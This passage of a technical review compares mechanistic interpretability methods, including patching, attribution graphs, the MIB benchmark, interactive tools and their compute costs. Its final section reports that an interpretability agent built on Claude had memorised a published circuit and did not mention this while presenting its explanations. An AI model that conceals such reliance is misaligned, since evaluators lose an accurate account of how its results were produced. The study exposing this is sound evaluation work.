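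They acknowledge that their objection to attribution graphs also applies to their own graphs. Each edge is a gradient estimate, so a researcher can't use it to predict the effect of a large change in the source's activation, and therefore can't calculate the model's output from the graph alone. A transcoder with frozen attention does provide an explicit formula for each step, but the formula describes the replacement model rather than the original.

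Decomposing the original weights does not guarantee a true explanation either. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a learned decomposition may reflect its own training objective. VPD counts a part as simple if it has rank one and the model rarely needs it, but Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that these are only proxies for computational simplicity, which nobody knows how to measure in general. VPD also uses a second neural network to select which parts are needed for each input, and it does not explain how that network selects them.

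The evidence also comes mostly from the methods' developers and from very small models. The largest language model that has been fully decomposed has 67 million parameters, whereas researchers had already applied transcoders to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in 2025. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that decomposing frontier models would require scaling the methods up by several orders of magnitude, with no known mechanisms to check the results against.

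## Which methods find the right components

Researchers have no list of a large model's true mechanisms, so they test a method indirectly. They can switch off everything outside the circuit it finds and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. They can also run the method on a model whose circuit they already know and count how many of that circuit's edges the method finds.

Close agreement with exact patching of single components guarantees neither result, because patching one component at a time misses redundant components, such as the two inputs of an OR gate. Exact patching therefore needs testing like any other method, and it does not always perform best.

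### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with fixed pairs of prompts, so that researchers can compare methods on the same data. It leaves out models that fail a task, such as GPT-2 small, which got only 6% of the colour questions right.

| Task | What the model has to do | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Complete the sentences about Mary and John | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
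| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | Llama |
| Colours | Pick an object's colour, which the prompt states, from four options | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| Easy science | Answer multiple-choice school questions | Gemma, Llama |
| Hard science | The same, with harder questions | Llama |

Each method scores every edge. Mueller and colleagues then build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and give the edges outside each circuit their values from the corrupted prompt. For a circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, they calculate the faithfulness f(k) from the logit difference with the same formula as for sparse feature circuits, so f is 0 with no edges intact and 1 with all of them. The two scores are areas under or around the curve of f(k):

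CPR (circuit performance ratio) = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD (circuit-model distance) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. A high CPR means that the circuits do the task well, and a CMD of 0 means that they behave exactly like the full model. If a circuit drops heads that work against the right answer, its faithfulness can reach 1.4. That raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.4 in CMD. For CPR, the circuits keep the edges with the highest signed scores, and for CMD those with the largest absolute scores.

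With a random ranking, circuits recover almost nothing even with half of the edges, and f reaches 1 only when all the edges are present. A straight line between those two points gives a triangle with an area of 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25, so CPR is about 0.25 and CMD about 0.75.

Circuits with up to 10% of the edges determine only a tenth of either score, so a near-perfect CMD is weak evidence about the small circuits that researchers most want. If every circuit with 1% of the edges or fewer recovered nothing and every larger one were perfect, CMD would still round to 0.01. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, which is already more than most people could read as an explanation.

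### Results on ordinary models

Two of the methods in the benchmark work differently from patching and its gradient estimates. Uniform gradient sampling, from Li and Janson, learns a mask by weakening edges by random amounts and using gradient descent to find a small set that keeps the output close to the full model's. The information flow routes method uses no corrupted prompt or intervention. It gives an edge a high score if the sender's output is close to the receiver's whole input. Suppose a receiver gets (3, 1), the sum of (2, 1) from one sender and (1, 0) from another. The first sender's vector differs from the input by 1 in total and the second's by 3. Subtracting these differences from 4, the sum of the input's absolute entries, leaves 3 and 1, so the edges score 0.75 and 0.25.

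The table lists CMD first and CPR second. EAP is edge attribution patching. EAP-IG moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other and averages the gradients along the way. The layer-by-layer variant moves the activations of each layer separately.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, colours | Llama, names | Llama, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.74 / 0.25 | 0.74 / 0.25 |
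| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.85 | 0.18 / 0.82 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.01 / 2.08 | 0.22 / 0.98 |
| EAP-IG, layer by layer | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.01 / 1.60 | 0.37 / 0.63 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.83 / 0.09 | 0.76 / 0.24 |

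EAP-IG did best on average, though plain EAP had a lower CMD on the hard science task. Exact patching was best on the names task in GPT-2 small but far behind on the same task in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. It also tests each edge separately, which they note may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. But the learned mask accounts for many edges at once, and it wasn't the top method either.

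One score is not enough to judge a method. On names in Qwen, EAP's CMD of 0.15 is far better than chance, but its CPR of 0.26 is slightly worse than a random ranking's. EAP seems to find edges that matter in Qwen without reliably separating the helpful ones from the harmful ones.

Information flow routes was close to random on most tasks but much better on arithmetic in Llama, with a CMD of 0.22 and a CPR of 0.89. Methods that score components instead of edges were at a disadvantage, because including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the circuits these methods find do poorly on both scores, but in their results a component-level version of integrated gradients had the highest CPR of all methods on the colour questions, in both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87).

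A separate track of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. In 17 + 25, for example, the model must carry a 1. If researchers patch the carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 42 to 32. In Llama, patching along directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS) gave the predicted answer in 54% of cases, averaged over layers, compared with 47% for a learned selection of ordinary vector entries and 38% for a selection of sparse autoencoder features. DAS had no such lead in Gemma, where all these methods scored between 31% and 33%.

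### Combining methods

The benchmark became a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2025. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, entered three combinations of methods. The first averages the edge scores of EAP and the two forms of EAP-IG. The second uses EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns a mask over edges. The mask shows how much each edge matters but not whether it helps or harms, so they recover the sign from EAP-IG or from the gradient with respect to the mask. The third averages all four sets of scores.

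| Method | Average CMD | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 0.04 | 1.59 |
| EAP-IG, then edge pruning | 0.04 | 1.75 |
| Average of all four | 0.03 | 1.83 |

These results are on hidden test data, for names in GPT-2 small and for names and colours in Qwen. The full combination improved CPR but only tied with EAP-IG on CMD, so its circuits did the task better without resembling the model more closely. About three-quarters of the CPR gain came from names in GPT-2 small. Mondorf and colleagues chose the settings for edge pruning by minimising CMD − CPR on validation data, which tunes the method directly to the benchmark.

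Arora and colleagues report that relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a modified backward pass, is the best attribution method on the benchmark. They developed the method themselves, in parallel with Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, so this is not an independent evaluation.

Edge-level methods also outperformed component-level methods on a new task. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. They applied the benchmark's procedure to base and chat versions of Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They limited faithfulness to values between 0 and 1, so a circuit could not raise its score by outperforming the model. On this version of CPR, EAP-IG scored between 0.92 and 0.97, EAP between 0.84 and 0.96, and the component-level methods between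 0.36 and 0.71. EAP-IG beat EAP in seven of eight comparisons.

### A planted circuit

Faithfulness doesn't show whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges or leaves out a backup route. To test for these errors, Mueller and colleagues followed an earlier project called InterpBench and trained a small transformer to carry out a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit. The model has six layers of four heads, and they know which edges belong to the circuit. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it. The table compares this score with the CMD for names in GPT-2 small.

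| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, layer by layer | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP with corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
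| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The rankings in the two columns differ sharply. EAP-IG, the best method on average for faithfulness, does no better than information flow routes on the planted circuit. EAP with mean ablation ranks planted edges slightly better than EAP with corrupted prompts, although its circuits in GPT-2 small are far less faithful. Mueller and colleagues expected corrupted prompts to give better faithfulness, because the evaluation uses the same prompts to replace everything outside the circuit. The planted-circuit results suggest that this match explains much of the advantage.

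Exact patching has the strangest result, a score of 0.28, which is well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72. Using too few examples should move the score towards 0.5, not below it, so the cause may be systematic, such as ranking edges with large negative effects last.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one small model. The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. A model trained to contain one tidy circuit may also lack the redundancy that makes ordinary models difficult to analyze.

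### Whether a circuit holds for other prompts

The corrupted prompt partly defines the task. In the benchmark's sentences about Mary and John, it replaces the second "John" with a random third name. Mueller and colleagues note that such a replacement changes the task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random one.

Results can also change with the test data. The hidden test set for names uses people and objects that do not occur in the public data, yet EAP-IG scored about the same on both in GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 1.89 on the hidden set and 1.85 on the public one. But on hard science questions in Llama, EAP's CPR fell from 0.82 on the public set to 0.26 on the hidden one, about the level of a random ranking. Its CMD barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Each set had 586 questions, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the drop in CPR.

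Owusu and colleagues tested whether circuits transfer between related prompts and related models. Circuits for low and high irrelevant numbers transferred well within a model, and their scores were distributed almost identically across the layers (correlation above 0.99). Small circuits transferred less reliably between a base model and its chat version. Roughly the same layers remained important after further training, but the training changed which edges in them mattered most.

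### Ranking components without corrupted prompts

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to make circuits less dependent on the choice of corrupted prompt by using paraphrases instead. Their method, spectral circuit analysis, takes gradients with respect to the weights, whereas attribution patching takes them with respect to activations.

1. Take 100 prompts for a task and write five paraphrases of each. Compute the gradient of the task's score for every paraphrase and average the five, so that effects of the wording tend to cancel.
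2. For each layer's attention heads, and separately for its MLP, collect the 100 averaged gradients in a matrix. Use singular value decomposition to keep the fewest directions that account for 95% of the squared singular values.
3. Score each component by multiplying the consistency of its layer's gradients by the component's share of those directions, adjusted for its number of parameters.

Zhang and colleagues measure consistency by scaling each gradient to length 1, averaging the scaled gradients, and taking the length of the average. Two gradients in the same direction give 1, two at right angles give 0.71, and two opposite ones give 0. All heads in a layer have the same consistency, so their ranking within the layer depends only on their shares of the directions.

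In the method's main run on the sentences about Mary and John, all ten top-ranked heads belonged to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. Over three repetitions, precision in the top ten averaged 0.93. Over the full ranking of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the method did worse than the EAP family, with an average precision of 0.69 against 0.86 to 0.89. It ranked name movers very high but tended to miss induction and duplicate token heads, which act earlier in the circuit.

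Zhang and colleagues also patched the top-ranked heads on twelve tasks and measured how quickly this closed the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. In GPT-2 small, their method was close to the EAP family on nine tasks. On the other three, it needed about 20 to 40 heads to close 80% of the gap, compared with 5 to 15 for EAP-IG. In Pythia-160M, it was close on only six tasks. On two of the remaining tasks, the gap was so small that dividing by it made every method's score meaningless. They describe the test inconsistently, as restoring clean activations (denoising) in one passage and inserting corrupted ones (noising) in another. This matters for interpreting the results because noising and denoising can identify different components.

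The method still needs careful preparation. The score is usually a logit difference, which requires choosing a wrong answer to compare with the right one, and the paraphrases have to follow strict rules. For the task about ranges of years, every paraphrase must end in "the year" and the first two digits. It is also unclear how much the paraphrases contribute. Precision in the top ten fell from 0.97 with two paraphrases to 0.87 with fifteen, even though averaging more of them should remove more noise.

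The model does not necessarily depend on a component that this method finds. In Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues classified two components as specific to the sentences about names, but found that they had almost no effect on that task (a change of −0.05 in the logit difference). They present the method as a complement to patching and suggest using it to choose what to patch.

### Why weight-based methods are mostly missing

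None of the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested ranks edges from the weights alone. The benchmark requires a separate ranking for each task, but a composition score between two heads is the same for every task. Submitting the same ranking each time would test whether the heads can communicate, not whether they do so on the task's prompts. The parts found by parameter decomposition also fit the format poorly, because one part can act in several heads at once.

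The closest existing test of weight-based methods is Yamagiwa and colleagues' comparison of measures on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, but it covers only one known circuit. A fair test would need a model with planted circuits for many tasks, so that every connection in the weights had a known purpose.

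## What each method costs and which ones interactive tools offer

Much of the choice between methods depends on the resources each one requires, including passes through the model, memory, any prior training, and the time people spend writing prompts and interpreting results. With unlimited compute, a researcher could patch every component exactly and would have little use for estimates.

### Passes through the model

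For GPT-2 small and one pair of 15-token prompts, patching each of the 144 heads at each position takes 2,160 forward passes, and patching each of the 36,864 neurons at each position takes 552,960. Attribution patching covers both with two forward passes and one backward pass, about as much computation as four forward passes.

| Method | Passes for one pair of prompts | GPT-2 small, in forward passes |
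|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of heads | One per head and position | 2,160 |
| Exact patching of neurons | One per neuron and position | 552,960 |
| Path patching of every edge | Two per edge, plus two | About 65,000 |
| Attribution patching | Two forward, one backward | 4 |
| AtP* with both corrections | The same, plus up to two forward and one backward per layer | About 30 |
| Composition scores from the weights | None | 0 |

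Most of the compute in AtP*, the corrected method from Kramár and colleagues, goes to GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer. The repeated passes all reuse the activations from one clean run. Their compute is equivalent to 24 forward passes in GPT-2 small and would be equivalent to 160 in an 80-layer model.

The compute in every row except the last also grows with the number of prompt pairs. With 100 pairs, exact patching of heads takes 216,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes the equivalent of 400. Doubling the prompt length doubles the number of exact patches and roughly doubles the work in each, so exact patching needs about four times as much compute, while attribution patching needs only twice as much. In an extreme case, Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, and testing them all at 100 patched runs a second would take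 about ten months for a single pair of prompts.

Composition scores can be computed without running the model. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, each with 12 × 12 pairs of heads, for a total of 9,504 head pairs. To compare what one head writes with what another reads, a researcher multiplies a 64 by 768 matrix by a 768 by 64 matrix, which takes about 3.1 million multiplications. All 9,504 pairs take about 30 billion, roughly as many as 16 forward passes on a 15-token prompt. Queries, keys and values each need their own set of scores. The researcher computes the scores only once, however many prompts they study later.

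### Batching and restarting

Exact patching takes less time than 2,160 separate passes would, because a researcher can run the patches in batches. Each batch sends many copies of the prompt through the model together, with a different combination of head and position patched in each copy. With 240 copies per batch, nine batches cover every head and position. The number of multiplications stays the same, but the processor reads the model's weights from memory once per batch instead of once per patch. For short prompts, reading the weights can take longer than the arithmetic. Memory limits batch size because each copy needs space for its own activations.

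Researchers can reduce computation by starting each patched run at the patched layer. A patch in the tenth layer cannot affect the first nine, so the run can start from a saved copy of the residual stream that enters the tenth. If patches are spread evenly across the layers of a 12-layer model, the average run computes at most 6.5 layers.

Token positions allow a similar saving. Attention reads only the current and earlier positions, so a patch at the tenth token leaves the first nine unchanged. Over 15 positions, the average run has to compute eight. With both savings, the head patches take as much arithmetic as

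2,160 × (6.5/12) × (8/15) = 624 full passes

The same calculation for neurons gives about 160,000, which is still 40,000 times the compute of attribution patching. Batching and restarting make exact patching of heads easy in a small model, but they don't change how the required compute grows with the number of components.

### Memory, training and human work

Attribution patching needs fewer passes than exact patching but more memory, because it stores the gradients and the activations from both runs. At two bytes per number, one set of Chinchilla's neuron activations takes up 5.4 gigabytes, so all three sets take up about 16 gigabytes for one pair of prompts. Exact patching only needs the saved activations of the components it is about to patch.

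| Method | Extra memory | Training beforehand | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | Activations from one run | None | Write matched prompts and choose a score |
| Attribution patching | Activations from two runs, and gradients | None | The same, then check the largest estimates |
| Attribution graphs | Transcoders | Transcoders | Group features and test the graph |
| Composition scores | Little | None | Work out what a connection does, and check it on prompts |
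| Parameter decomposition | All the parts, and the network that selects them | The decomposition | Work out what each part does |

Transcoders can be much larger than the model they explain. With 24,576 features per layer, a set of ordinary transcoders for GPT-2 small would have 12 × 24,576 × 2 × 768 = 453 million weights, 3.7 times the model's parameter count. In a cross-layer transcoder, each first-layer feature has 12 output vectors, each second-layer feature has 11, and so on, which brings the total to 1.7 billion weights. Researchers have to train all these weights before they can draw a graph, but can then reuse them for any prompt.

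Parameter decomposition also takes a lot of computation up front. Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version used about 7% of the computation of a full decomposition, but it covers only one task. If other tasks needed the same amount, a full decomposition would take less computation in total for 15 or more tasks.

The human work is harder to measure. In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) say that a patching study needs a dataset, a score and contrasting examples written by hand before the search for important edges can begin. They argue that this work limits the use of patching in interactive tools, even where software automates the search.

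*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a patching tool, describes a workshop that suggests the difficulty lies in designing the experiment. The tool's developers taught 13 philosophy graduate students to use the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at every layer to show which token each state is closest to. Nine of the ten who finished found potentially interesting behaviour on their own prompts. The students had little trouble writing single prompts but struggled to design experiments that would support a general conclusion, and one wrote more variants than they could read the results of. Patching also requires two prompts that differ minimally and lead to different, predictable next tokens.

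### What the corrections cost

Correcting an attribution patching estimate for a single head can take more compute than patching that head exactly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that its second-order correction takes one forward and two backward passes per head, or about five forward passes. Integrated gradients with ten points takes ten forward and ten backward passes per head, or about 30 forward passes. An exact patch takes one forward pass per head and has no approximation error. The paper measures its errors on the five heads with the largest exact effects, so it must have used exact patches to identify them. The correction may still help explain why an estimate is wrong.

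The paper's running times are also hard to reconcile. On models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, it reports 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task for the second-order correction. It leaves out integrated gradients because it estimates that method would take about 25 GPU-days. But by the paper's own count, integrated gradients needs five times as many backward passes as the correction, which would suggest 12 to 144 GPU-hours, or six GPU-days at most. The paper also gives results on all four large-model tasks for a version of the correction with five second-order steps, which needs as many backward passes as integrated gradients with ten points. The 25 GPU-day estimate is therefore weak evidence that integrated gradients is impractical at this scale.

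Zhang and colleagues timed Guided-AP, which uses exact patches of a few neurons to correct the estimates for a whole layer. They compared it with patching the neurons with the largest estimates until the total error fell to 1% of the total effect. The table gives seconds per layer in Gemma-2-9B.

| Task | Guided-AP | Its error | Exact patches needed to reach 1% | Time for these patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
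| Names | 2.08 | 0.94% | 2,416 | 16.37 |
| Facts | 1.30 | 1.20% | 5,664 | 21.84 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.25 | 0.71% | 32 | 0.43 |

Guided-AP was 7.9 times faster on names, but it missed the target on facts, and on agreement it took almost three times as long as checking 32 neurons. The best choice depends on how many neurons have large errors, which a researcher doesn't know in advance. The times on names and facts work out to about 4 to 7 milliseconds per exact patch. At that rate, patching all 14,336 neurons of a layer would take about one to two minutes per prompt.

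The version of Guided-AP that learns each component's typical error across prompts needs more compute at the start. Where correcting average effects helps, Zhang and colleagues project that the method makes up for this extra compute after 500 to 2,700 prompts. When it learns which components to verify, that takes 1,900 to 24,000 prompts at the smallest budget. They calculated these figures from the compute each step needs and did not time analyses of that length. Wang and colleagues used a little over 200 pairs of prompts for each path-patching effect, so a study of that size would do better to use its compute for additional exact patches.

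### Tools for researchers

In May 2023, a developer published an interactive tool for the two simplest methods, ablation and freezing. It displayed the model as a map in which attention layers and MLPs add to a central residual stream. For each head, it showed the attention pattern over the text and provided controls to ablate or freeze the head. The tool ran alongside a notebook, so users could also change the model's internal state with their own code and see the result in the display. The developer wanted to make finding and explaining circuits faster, and planned to add patching, gradient-based and weight-based interactions.

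Later tools each cover part of that plan. Code libraries are the most flexible and can carry out nearly any method in this field, but they require programming. TransformerLens gives access to the activations of many models through a common set of names, and several other tools use it internally. NNsight lets researchers write an experiment on their own computer and run it on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that hosts large open models.

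The choice of library has little effect on speed. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) compares local runs of NNsight, TransformerLens, baukit and pyvene, and finds comparable times for activation patching on all three models tested. Running the experiment on NDIF adds a roughly constant communication delay but avoids loading the model's weights. It was faster than running on the researchers' own cluster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. The delay matters most when a researcher sends many small requests. If it were one second, sending 2,160 head patches separately would add 36 minutes, so it would be better to put many patches in each request.

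OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, released in March 2024 (InfoQ, 2024), lets users take a first look at a model without writing code. OpenAI built it for GPT-2 models and the sparse autoencoders trained on them. According to the announcement, *Transformer Debugger*, the tool can help answer questions such as why a model outputs one token instead of another, or why a head attends to a particular token. It identifies heads, neurons and learned features that contribute to the behaviour and shows automatically written explanations of what activates them. Users can then intervene in the forward pass and see the effect.

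The LM Transparency Tool from Meta scores the connections behind a prediction without using interventions. It uses information flow routes, one of the methods in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, and hides connections that score below a threshold. Clicking on an attention connection shows which heads are responsible for it, and clicking on an MLP shows which neurons contributed most. The tool can also project each head's or neuron's output onto the vocabulary to show which tokens it promotes. Tufanov and colleagues tested it with models of up to 30 billion parameters.

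The method is described as 100 times faster than typical patching-based alternatives, but the speedup must vary between models because the number of patches grows with the number of components. Despite its speed, the method was close to random on most of the benchmark's tasks. A user who sees only the connections above the threshold can't tell from the display whether an important one is missing.

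Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, present a tool that can change a hidden state without a second prompt. The user picks a position and layer, and the tool replaces one token's vector there with another's. If h is the state, and e_old and e_new are the two token vectors scaled to length 1, the new state is

h′ = h + (h · e_old)(e_new − e_old)

For example, if h = (3, 1), e_old = (1, 0) and e_new = (0, 1), then h′ = (0, 4). Brunello and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to reverse 13843234. It answered 43234381, with the 8 and the last 3 swapped. When they injected the vector for "8" before the error, the model produced all eight digits correctly but then added an extra 3. They suggest that the extra digit may be a side effect of inserting a vector that the model did not compute at that layer.

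The main public tool for attribution graphs is the viewer on Neuronpedia. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced it together with a library that generates the graphs for popular open models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research. Users can explore a graph without training the transcoders, which is the most resource-intensive step, but they still have to group features and decide whether the graph is right.

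| Tool | Main method | Code needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool of May 2023 | Ablating and freezing heads | Optional |
| TransformerLens, NNsight | Any, if the user writes it | Yes |
| Transformer Debugger | Finding components and intervening on them | No |
| LM Transparency Tool | Information flow routes | No |
| InTraVisTo | Injecting token vectors | No |
| Neuronpedia's graph viewer | Attribution graphs | No |
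| PatchLens | Activation patching | No |

### Patching by drag and drop

PatchLens lets people without a background in machine learning use activation patching. It runs in a browser, using models on NDIF that range from GPT-2 to a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Each prompt appears as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer, and each cell shows the token that the logit lens decodes from the state there. To patch, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto the same layer of the other prompt's grid. In one example, dragging the layer 20 state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower onto the last token of "Colosseum" in the other prompt changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

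Each patch takes only three forward passes, but PatchLens patches one position in one layer at a time. Lincroft and colleagues decided against patching several places at once to keep the idea simple. A full sweep of an 80-layer model on a ten-token prompt would take 800 drags. The tool can demonstrate what a patch is, but it isn't practical for finding where in the model a fact matters. The logit lens also shows only which words in the model's vocabulary a state resembles, so the word in a cell may not be the information that made the patch work.

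Lincroft and colleagues recruited people without formal training in AI and compared 32 who used PatchLens with 29 who used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the architecture of GPT-2. Afterwards, PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 out of 13 questions correctly, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. These results rule out a large advantage for PatchLens, but the tools may teach equally well or Transformer Explainer may teach more, because the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.2 questions.

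Part of the gap may come from the test. One question used the word "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches and the PatchLens tutorial doesn't mention. Without that question, the difference fell to 0.91 out of 12. More importantly, Lincroft and colleagues included only topics that both tools could teach, such as how a model produces text one token at a time, so the test had no questions about patching. The result therefore doesn't show whether anyone learned to interpret a patch.

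PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did, at 3.45 out of 5 against 3.30, although they answered fewer questions correctly. They also reported lower mental demand, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8, which was the only clear difference among the four measures of experience. Both tools scored below the usual usability benchmark of 68 out of 100. PatchLens users complained more about the interface, while Transformer Explainer users complained more about jargon. One PatchLens user spent a long time on the drag-and-drop patching and doubted that it had worked. Lincroft and colleagues had anticipated this problem, because a patch with no effect can look like a broken tool to a beginner.

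The groups differed most in what they tried. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Many adapted examples from the tutorial, for instance by asking the model about a favourite pet it had supposedly heard of earlier. But the PatchLens tutorial suggests in every unit that users write their own prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, so the difference may be due as much to the instructions as to patching.

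### Few tools for reading weights

Of the three families, weight-based methods have the least support in interactive tools. None of the tools described above calculates composition scores or displays the token-to-token tables of a head's QK and OV circuits. Researchers can do both in a few lines of code with a library such as TransformerLens, which may be one reason these tools don't include them. The LM Transparency Tool shows which tokens a head promotes, but only for its output on the current prompt.

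Weightpedia, which Neuronpedia recommends, is the closest thing to an interactive tool for weights. It is a reference by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim for individual weights of OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer. Its entries cover only that unusual model and don't apply to GPT-2 or Llama.

This gap is surprising because composition scores for GPT-2 small are the same for every user and prompt, so a website could calculate them once and show them instantly. Users would still need a way to test a connection by path patching on their own prompts.

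### Agents that run the experiments

AI agents could take over some of the human work, such as writing prompts and deciding what to patch next. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model. They told it which components belonged to a circuit and asked it to explain what each one does. It could write new prompts and use the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. In each round, it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. Afterwards, the same model grouped the components by similar function.

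They tested the agent on six circuits that other researchers had already explained, including two for the sentences about Mary and John. A second AI model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component analysis, and its explanations often agreed with the published ones. But a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation without running any experiments, did about as well, so the extra calls brought no consistent benefit on this test.

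Haklay and colleagues doubt that the test measures what it is meant to. Claude had memorised the circuit for names in GPT-2 small and could list its heads and their roles without running anything. It didn't mention this during the analysis, and its explanations mostly avoided the published terms. The judge also showed signs of knowing the circuit. On other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

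To find out how much the system relied on memory, they gradually replaced the experimental results with shuffled ones. Performance fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the system was using the evidence to some extent. Below that level, performance hardly changed, which could mean either that Claude filled in the rest from memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

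The published explanations are also an unreliable standard for grading an agent. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would score lower because it disagreed with the published label.

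They propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model. They swap the heads' QK circuits and measure how far the next-token probabilities move, do the same for the OV circuits, and average the two distances. A good grouping should place heads with small distances together. For each head, let a be its average distance to others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

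s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.2. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the average scores.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Without experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
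| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both AI systems beat random grouping on every circuit, but neither consistently beat the other. The published groups always scored highest or tied for highest, although a score of 0.02 for coloured objects is little evidence of distinct groups. Scores also varied considerably between runs of the same system.

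The swap test could miss that two heads do the same job. Such heads are often in different layers, where the residual stream contains different information, so exchanging their weights could disrupt the model. The test also checks only how heads are grouped, so an agent could group the name movers correctly, describe them as heads that detect punctuation, and still get full marks.
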